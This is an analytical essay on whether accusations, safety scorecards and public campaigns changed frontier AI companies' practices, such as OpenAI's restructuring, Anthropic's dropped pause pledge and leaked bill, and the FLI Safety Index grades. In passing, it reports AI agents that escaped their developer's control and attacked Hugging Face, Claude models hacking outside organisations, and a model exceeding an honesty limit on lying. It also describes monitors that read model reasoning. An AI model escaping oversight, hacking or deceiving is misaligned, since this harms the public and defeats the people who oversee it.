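In August OpenAI strengthened the protection it had admitted was inadequate. It said it now monitored every use of its forthcoming model Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, for risky actions and misalignment. The monitors read the model's reasoning and trigger a security response that can interrupt it, whereas the February system could only review events afterwards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the urgency of its safety work to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, but did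 not mention the February dispute.

California also acted, but in response to the attack. In September Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation, and by early October he had served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

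The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", while OpenAI complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem it said every major AI lab has identified. Bonta's office says OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about such incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

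### xAI's late documents and its honesty test

xAI had promised at the Seoul summit to have a safety framework ready by February 2025. What it published that month was a draft which, Gallagher writes, "largely consisted of placeholders". The company said it would produce a revised version within three months. In May the Midas Project pointed out that this deadline had passed as well.

On 9 July xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were among the sharpest critics, objecting that xAI had skipped a step that other leading developers usually take. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't judge the tests without published results. xAI published a card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the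 release, along with a full safety framework.

xAI's framework made the company easier to criticise because it set a 50 percent limit on lying in the MASK honesty test. Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded that limit about a week later, and AI Lab Watch noticed. Around the end of September, The Information reported AI Lab Watch's charge under a headline that presented the violation as fact. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly".

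xAI's defence, that the limit did not apply to a coding model, is weaker than OpenAI's in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. OpenAI could at least point to a phrase about autonomy in its own table. As Gallagher describes xAI's rule, a model over the limit cannot be deployed, and she mentions no exception for coding. There may still be a sensible case for one, because MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and a user who wants a program debugged may seldom create that kind of pressure. But a company that believes this should write the exception into the rule before the release.

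In November xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, one point below the limit. It's unclear whether xAI took its rule more seriously after the criticism or the new model happened to be a little more honest. A score this close to the limit also raises the suspicion that the company aimed to get just under it. Even then, the rule would have had some effect on the model, though possibly a narrow one.

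### Google's late model card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card for it on 16 April. Google said the March version was experimental and that documentation would come with the full release. Critics thought the card had too little information to show whether Google had followed its own safety framework.

PauseAI took up the case that summer, protesting outside Google DeepMind's London office at the end of June. On 29 August it published an open letter, signed by 60 UK parliamentarians, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including some by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

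Google's reply addressed testing, but much of the complaint was about disclosure. A company can test a model thoroughly and still leave the public uninformed for weeks while people are already using it. Calling the model "experimental" is also a weak defense, since a dangerous capability is just as dangerous in an experimental version that anyone can use.

A similar argument began after Google released an upgraded Deep Think on 12 February 2026. In this mode, Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. The upgrade scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase. Google said at first that its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro covered the upgrade.

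A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that the public had therefore used a frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to an older model's evaluation. Google had said in the meantime that it had done additional safety evaluations. If it had, its remaining fault was again inadequate disclosure.

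### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to introducing stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability, and to pausing if it couldn't. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause.

The new policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and separately lists more ambitious ones that it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It replaces some firm commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that Anthropic (2026) describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The company also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic said that its models at the time did not yet require outside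 review.

Anthropic credited the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters were part of a stricter set of safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original.

But Anthropic had hoped that the thresholds would also persuade others that AI was becoming dangerous, and the scientific evidence was too inconclusive for that. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

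Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic expected the safeguards for its highest levels to be very hard for one company to achieve. In a report Anthropic cited, RAND judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined those levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

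These arguments explain why Anthropic might have had to pause, but not why it shouldn't. A pause pledge is meant for cases where a company can't make its model safe enough. The case for dropping it depends on a further claim. Jared Kaplan defended the decision by arguing that a company can't hold back alone while its competitors race ahead. If the others are less careful, a pause by Anthropic might even leave the world worse off. That could be right, but the same argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge in the hope of starting "a race to the top".

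Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing firms that pay for training would not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Gallagher quotes them and fears that the rest of the industry will follow Anthropic's example.

But she accepts much of Anthropic's diagnosis, and thinks the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. She wants someone other than the companies to write the standards, as in American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. She cites an opposing view from Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, who thinks the technology is changing too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards. An expert body would partly answer his objection because it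 could revise its rules faster than a legislature, but no such body exists for frontier AI.

Anthropic does not appear to have restored the pledge. When the Future of Life Institute graded developers in July 2026, it counted Anthropic among those that had weakened or voided their promises to pause. The arrangement Anthropic announced with METR in October goes further than the outside review in version 3.0, because METR's staff work inside the company and publish their own assessments. They can tell the public that Anthropic is taking too great a risk, but the arrangement does not oblige Anthropic to stop.

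### Did the charges cause the changes?

Some company disclosures came before the watchdog action that might seem to have prompted them. OpenAI published its note about the "ambiguous" clause with the model, before the Midas Project made its accusation, so the accusation can't have prompted the note, although OpenAI may have expected to be accused. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro more than two months before PauseAI's protest. Earlier complaints in the press may have sped up the card's release, but Google had already said that documentation would follow.

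The xAI documents pass the first two tests more clearly. Critics asked for a framework and for a Grok 4 card, and xAI published both in August 2025, a little over three months after the Midas Project's complaint about the framework. But Nolan notes that the European Union began requiring frontier developers to have a safety framework that same month. That requirement is enough to explain the framework, but it explains the Grok 4 card less well. Criticism from researchers at rival companies probably helped bring about the card, since xAI recruits from the same small pool of people.

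OpenAI's new monitoring closely matches what the Midas Project said in February was missing. But the July attack seems to have prompted the change more than the group's warning did, since OpenAI acted six months after the warning but within weeks of the attack, and named the attack as a reason. The warning may have helped staff who wanted better monitoring, though I know of no evidence that it did. It did put the gap on the public record, which made it harder for OpenAI to claim in July that nobody had pointed it out.

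I found no company among these cases that credited a watchdog with changing its mind. Companies have a reason not to, so this is only weak evidence that the watchdogs had no influence. The evidence that the changes last is also mixed. About a week after publishing its first full framework, xAI released the model that critics later said violated it, and Google was in another dispute over undisclosed evaluations less than a year after its first. The companies' concessions were mostly documents, which are easy to produce, and I know of none that withdrew a model because of these charges.

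| Charge | Company's answer | Later change | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI missed its deadline for a safety framework (May 2025) | No clear public answer | Full framework, August 2025 | Mainly the new EU duty; criticism may have helped |
| xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (July 2025) | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities | Card published 20 August 2025 | Probably criticism, especially from rivals' researchers |
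| xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 over its own honesty limit (September 2025) | The limit did not apply to a coding model | Grok 4.1 Thinking scored just under the limit, November 2025 | Unclear |
| Google documented Gemini 2.5 Pro late and thinly (spring 2025; PauseAI letter, 29 August 2025) | The first version was experimental; Google was keeping its commitments | Model card, 16 April 2025, before PauseAI's campaign | Google's existing plan, perhaps hurried by early criticism |
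| Google upgraded Deep Think without publishing new evaluations (February 2026) | Existing evaluations applied; later, it had done more | Gemini 3.1 Pro released with its own card a week later | Probably the normal release schedule |
| OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards (February 2026) | The clause applies only to models with long-range autonomy | Monitoring of all agentic uses of Astra, August 2026 | Mainly the Hugging Face attack and Astra's capabilities |
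| Anthropic abandoned its pause pledge (February 2026) | One company can't meet the highest standards or hold back alone | Pledge not restored; METR staff placed inside the company, October 2026 | No sign that criticism of the change caused it; outside review was already part of the new policy |

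## Do companies change when they are graded on safety?

A charge like the Midas Project's concerns one company and one rule. Graders assess the same companies repeatedly, so a scorecard can in principle show whether a company improved after a bad grade. The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has been published four times since November 2024, most recently as *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Because competition may reward profit over safety, the institute hopes that comparable grades will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

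### How the institute arrives at a grade

For the summer 2026 edition, the institute picked nine companies, mainly by their models' rank on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparations against losing control of very capable AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence came from material published up to 3 June 2026 and a 35-question survey that five of the companies returned.

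Seven outside reviewers then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Each domain therefore makes up a sixth of the overall score, although information sharing has ten indicators and governance has four.

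One indicator grades companies on how much of their whistleblowing policy outsiders can read. Companies that publish nothing are in the lowest tier, followed by those that publish fragments and then those that publish the whole policy. To reach a higher tier, a company must also disclose how many reports it receives and what it does about them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), which contains the evidence for the December 2025 edition, recorded that Anthropic had no public policy but planned to share more soon. By June 2026, the institute's staff could link to a public policy.

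A second indicator covers the policy's quality. The institute's staff scored it from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points, most taken from international standards, and gave 0 wherever they had no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7. It got 10 for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework, but 0 on whether it tells whistleblowers within three months what it has done and 0 on whether it measures how well the system works.

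The reviewers saw these scores alongside facts about each company's legal structure and past treatment of dissenters, and gave one grade for the whole governance domain. Anthropic got a B, up from a B- in December. Publishing the policy probably helped, but nobody outside the panel can say how much. Anthropic had received an A- in July 2025, when it had not published a policy and the domain also covered lobbying.

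Reviewers can also mark a company down for not following its policy. Meta's policies averaged 4.7, not far below Anthropic's, but it got a D+ for governance. The Future of Life Institute says this was partly because Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

### Four editions of grades

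The 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*. For 2024, a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes IEEE Spectrum, which reported a C for Anthropic, a failing grade for Meta and D+ or lower for the other four companies.

| Company | November 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
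|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
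| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

Small changes in the scores in this table mean very little, because the institute keeps changing how it grades. It used 33 indicators in July 2025, 35 in December and 37 in July 2026, when it added the handling of major safety incidents and military use of AI. The panel grew from six reviewers to eight, then shrank to seven when two left and one joined. DeepSeek's conduct may have changed somewhat, but probably not as much as its score, which nearly tripled in five months and then lost most of the gain.

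OpenAI's grade slipped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03 points to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. (In one passage of its report, the institute still calls the 2.28 a C+.) If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them marking OpenAI down by a full letter would lower its overall score by about 0.03. The slip is therefore no evidence that OpenAI became less safe.

Meta's rise of 0.22 points is more credible, because its grades improved in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. It had published a more detailed framework, run more evaluations and answered the survey for the first time. But its grade for current harms fell, and it still got an F for existential safety.

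xAI's score fell by 0.52 points, more than any other company's except DeepSeek's. Reviewers criticised "gaping holes" in its risk assessment and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI also stopped answering the survey, which may have cost it some marks, although the institute reused some of its earlier answers.

The reviewers' most serious finding was that the top four companies had weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitment, and that Meta had backslid too. Another judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December to B-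 in July, which would have led anyone who saw only the grades to conclude that its commitments had become stronger. Reviewers considered its framework the most detailed of the nine, and that seems to have counted for more than the weakened pledge.

### What companies did after being graded

More companies now answer the institute's questions. Three of seven appear to have done so in July 2025, and five of eight did in December, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined. The institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called this "a win for transparency". The number then stayed at five, because Meta started answering and xAI stopped.

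The survey answers are the clearest effect of the index, since the companies wrote them for the institute. They also make information public. Google has not published its whistleblowing policy, but it described the policy in its survey response, which the institute prints in an appendix. In an interview for *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, gave Google's openness about this policy as an example of improvement.

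The index is harder to credit for the whistleblowing policies that companies published themselves. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its non-disparagement clauses and before the first edition of the index. In July 2025 the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs in full. That month the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, began a campaign asking companies to do the same. Anthropic published a policy in December.

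This policy only partly matches what the institute had asked for. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), explains that the policy covers breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, while other misconduct is left to documents that remained private. AIWI considers Anthropic the first major AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. But SB 53 took effect two weeks later. The law requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. It doesn't require them to publish their whistleblowing policies, though the European Union's code of practice for AI developers suggests doing so. Anthropic therefore had at least four reasons to publish: the index, the campaign, the new law and the European code.

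OpenAI updated its own policy in January 2026. The Information described the update as OpenAI outdoing Anthropic and said it could push other companies to follow. If so, competition may have done more than the grades to spread the change, but by June 2026 only one of the four companies that the institute had advised to publish had done so.

No graded company appears to have publicly credited the index with a change in its safety practices. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". That is plausible, because someone at each company has to collect the answers and may find that the company doesn't have a good one. But Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and he gave no example of a decision that had changed.

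There is even less sign that grades have changed how companies train or release models. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants of how much a model might help someone carry out a biological attack. A year later, it reported that no company had run such trials on the flagship models it graded, and that outside testing of OpenAI's models finished only after a period of "broad internal use". In 2025 it had also asked every company to publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling AI as capable as humans. In 2026 reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy".

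This fits the pattern from the accusations against single companies, where critics mostly got companies to release documents. The index would also have trouble detecting other kinds of change. If a low grade led a company to cancel a risky training run without telling anyone, the institute's staff would have no evidence of it.

### SaferAI and Stanford

The French nonprofit SaferAI grades only what companies write in their safety frameworks. Its study *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers 12 companies and uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a company scores 0 percent on a criterion its framework doesn't mention and 100 percent for exemplary measures.

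In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher the previous October. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments. The Future of Life Institute, which also gives credit for research and testing, placed Google well ahead of Meta that same month.

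Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index asks a narrower question: how much do developers disclose about their models? It covers matters such as training data, model size and the effects of a model once people use it, and awards up to 100 points, one per indicator. The averages in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, work out as follows:

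| Year | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 41 |

The 21-point rise in 2024 is probably the best evidence that any of these scorecards changed what companies do, because Stanford used the same 100 indicators in both years. For the 2024 edition, Stanford asked developers to submit reports on their own practices. Part of the rise may therefore come from information that companies disclosed in order to be scored, though the public still gained that information.

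Most of the gain had disappeared by 2025, but not all of the fall reflects worse behaviour. Stanford made several indicators harder to satisfy and graded four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The other nine averaged about 50, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop.

Some of the decline looks real. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, far more than most of the other companies that faced the same harder indicators. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when Stanford approached them also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped submitting reports, in the same year that it began answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. A few companies kept improving, notably IBM, which reached 95, but IBM is not one of the developers whose recklessness worries people.

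### Are the grades any good?

Critics can fairly say that the index measures disclosure better than it measures safety, and the Future of Life Institute largely concedes this. It writes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and can't assess how well a company protects its models from theft. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business customers not to treat the grades as certificates of how a model will behave.

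The institute says it chose indicators on which it could identify meaningful differences between companies. The index also includes outcomes, such as safety test scores and reported harms, which can lower the grade of a company that discloses a lot. OpenAI got a B- for information sharing but a C for current harms, where reviewers cited a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. These are reasonable arguments for grading companies, but they don't justify reading a C+ as a measure of how likely a company is to cause a disaster.

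Mistral complained to Axios that the approach penalises developers who let anyone download and modify their models, since their customers add their own safety controls. The complaint may be partly right where the institute asks whether safeguards survive modification. But Mistral also got an F for safety frameworks and governance, and a company can publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy however it distributes its models.

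The reviewers also disagree with one another. In the governance domain, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the lack of any reported retaliation there. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping them consistent, and gives them a written scale. It keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid, but it could publish the range of grades in each domain without names. That would show whether a C reflects agreement or an average of B and D. Until the institute does this, only large gaps, such as the one between the top three companies and the rest, deserve much confidence.

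Companies can also target the indicators without changing their conduct. The institute lists ways each company could raise its score "with relatively modest effort". A company could, for example, publish an excellent whistleblowing policy and then ignore every report. AIWI has made the same point, and wants companies to publish how often staff use their whistleblowing systems and how many suffer retaliation. None of the nine companies got any marks for measuring this.

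The institute's main protection is a separate indicator on how companies have treated people who spoke up, for which it tells reviewers to give evidence from the past two years twice the weight of older cases. This worked reasonably well against Meta, but it works less well where the only evidence of good conduct would come from inside the company. Working to an indicator is harmless, though, when the indicator is itself the conduct people want. For example, a proper trial of whether a model helps amateurs make weapons is still useful if the company ran it only to get a better grade.

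It is harder to answer the objection that the Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI as well as grading companies. The institute called for a pause in 2023, and in October 2025 it gathered signatures for a statement opposing the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Its 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. Both are among the ten information-sharing indicators. If reviewers gave those ten equal weight, these two would account for a thirtieth of the overall grade, or at most about 0.14 points. That is too little to explain the drop in xAI's score, but it is several times the drop in OpenAI's.

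Some of the reviewers had taken public positions on AI companies or AI risk before they graded the companies. Sneha Revanur's organisation, Encode, publicly sided with the Midas Project against OpenAI four months before she and six others assigned the grades. Stuart Russell and David Krueger have both long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The institute replies that it chose the panel for expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", that the reviewers, not its staff, assign the grades, and that it publishes the evidence. It must mean mainly financial conflicts. Publishing the evidence is a better answer than claiming there are no conflicts, because a company that thinks its grade is unfair can point out any factual errors.

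The institute's campaigning probably doesn't explain the broad order of its ranking, because other graders reached a similar one. SaferAI also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second in 2025, though the two rankings are not independent because the institute borrows SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain. Stanford's team used different indicators, and it also placed xAI joint last and Anthropic second among the six companies it has scored in all three years. But Stanford's index measures only transparency, so its agreement is weak evidence that the companies at the top are safer.

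## Have public campaigns changed company structure or lobbying?

Accusations and grades have mostly led developers to publish documents. Some campaigners have sought changes that companies make less readily, such as changes to who controls them and which laws they lobby for. The largest of these campaigns tried to stop OpenAI from removing its business from a charity's control.

### OpenAI's restructuring

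OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and a cap limited what investors could earn, with any profit above the cap going to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it but no longer control it. The nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

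OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of those two states could go to court to block the plan. In April 2025 an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asked them to stop it. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, organised the letter, and the signatories included other former employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. The letter argued that the nonprofit's control existed to protect the public from dangerous AI, and that no payment to the nonprofit could make up for losing that control.

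On 5 May, within two weeks of the letter, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. No other company discussed so far has come as close to crediting its critics. But OpenAI had also been consulting Californian community groups about what its nonprofit should do, so the "civic leaders" may not have been the people who signed the letter.

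The campaign continued because OpenAI still planned to abolish the profit cap and had not explained what "control" would mean. In June the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published *The OpenAI Files*, an archive of concerns about OpenAI's governance and leadership. In August the Midas Project organised an open letter with seven questions for the company, including whether the nonprofit would keep its legal authority over the business and whether the cap would remain. More than 10,000 people eventually signed. Meanwhile, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several groups that had criticised the plan.

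Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose a revised restructuring plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the foundation can order the company to hold back a model. These terms give the campaigners a good part of what they asked for in April. However, OpenAI abolished the profit cap they wanted to keep, and nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, which left little separation between the two bodies.

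The attorneys general probably deserve most of the credit. The restructuring was worth a great deal to OpenAI, partly because SoftBank could withhold billions of dollars of investment if it didn't happen by the end of 2025. The attorneys general could block it, which gave them more leverage than an open letter could provide. Delaware's attorney general had also told a court in December 2024, four months before the letter appeared, that she was reviewing the plan, so the letter did not start the reviews.

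Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued to stop the conversion. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block it while the case went on but offered an early trial, so the lawsuit gave OpenAI a reason to choose a structure it could defend in court. It was probably not the main reason, because Musk's lawyer dismissed the May announcement as a dodge and the case continued, as OpenAI could have expected from a rival.

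It is harder to tell how much the campaign itself contributed. It gave the two attorneys general legal arguments and inside testimony from former staff, and showed them that well-known people would object if they approved the plan. This could plausibly have influenced them, and the final terms match the campaign's central demand. But the attorneys general already had a duty to protect charitable assets, and they might have insisted on nonprofit control without the campaign. The campaign seems to have been most useful because officials with legal power were already considering the question.

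### Anthropic's leaked bill

No such official oversaw Anthropic in October 2026, when campaigners attacked its lobbying. The company had long asked for strict federal rules. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and many of the company's usual allies thought it was weak.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes two parts of the bill that caused most of the anger. The first set out how the government could block a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official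 could suspend a model.

The second part concerned preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The bill would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that Anthropic's version made models much harder to block and set no licensing standards for evaluators. Developers would choose and pay the evaluators, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

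Mowshowitz pointed out that the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below the bill's thresholds, because it caused neither $1 billion in damage nor 50 casualties. The draft did require developers to report when a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems, so he went too far in suggesting that the bill would have ignored such an attack. The bill also let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, which he considered a big improvement on earlier proposals. But the court would first have had to find a much larger danger than the Hugging Face attack.

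Anthropic responded within four days. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, addressed the main criticisms. He wrote that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to revise the wording to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. The company told lawmakers that its language had been "not precise enough". He conceded less on blocking models. He defended the role of the courts because a government could abuse the power to halt a model, but he accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses that power.

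Calvin then asked more broadly what sort of company Anthropic was, and listed nine things that troubled him. Four concerned its business, such as $500 billion in computing deals and the resources it spends on using AI to speed up AI research. Two concerned its safety rules, namely the loss of the pause pledge and the thinner document it wrote to comply with SB 53. The last three were the leaked bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later backed away from, blaming misconfigured tests for incidents in which Claude hacked outside organisations.

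In a long reply, Dario Amodei thanked Calvin for his work and agreed that some of the examples "were mistakes by Anthropic". Mowshowitz, who reprinted the reply, thinks Amodei meant the last three. Amodei treated the business decisions as ordinary and defended the changes to the safety rules as necessary flexibility. He also stood by the "race to the top", his idea that a company at the frontier can raise the standard for all the others by showing that responsible practices are possible.

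Most of his reply was his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage. Two of them are persuasive, because a company that cared only about revenue would probably not have done them. Anthropic had its most capable class of model, Mythos, in February 2026 but kept it from general release until June, while selected partners used it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Its filters against biological weapons also block legitimate biologists, and competitors use this as a selling point with the same customers.

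Another item on Amodei's list is less convincing. He said that he had argued in June for giving the government the power to block models, when few others would. But Calvin had complained that Anthropic's own bill made this power very hard to use, and supporting the idea in an essay doesn't answer that. The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but little evidence of whether the bill was a good one.

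Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill by early December. The nearest thing is Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November with five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests. Set beside the leaked draft, the essay is closer to the critics on every point they disputed:

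| Issue | Leaked draft | Cimino, October | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Will revise the wording to protect more state powers | Federal law is a minimum; states can go further in many areas |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case | Keep the courts, but the bar can't be too high | Authorities, under clear procedures |
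| When they can block it | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties | "Probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds | When the risk is unacceptable, or safeguards don't match the model's abilities |
| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department, without licensing | Studying how to stop companies shopping for a lenient one | Government agencies or licensed third parties |

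Cimino's promise about state laws is one of the clearest responses to public criticism in the cases so far. It came within days, it addressed the objection, and he presented it as an answer to the critics. But Anthropic gave up only some wording in a proposal that Congress had not passed, and it can still argue for something weaker in private. The public learned what the company was asking for this time only because somebody leaked it.

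The November principles have more possible causes. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders want AI legislation. A company that expects a stricter law has good reason to propose one itself, and OpenAI's executives seem to have reached the same conclusion. The summer's incidents had made strong rules easier to defend, and Cimino had said in October that Anthropic was already working on proposals about evaluators and the pace of development. The backlash probably pushed the company further on state laws and licensing, where the essay closely follows the complaints, but it is unlikely to explain the whole essay.

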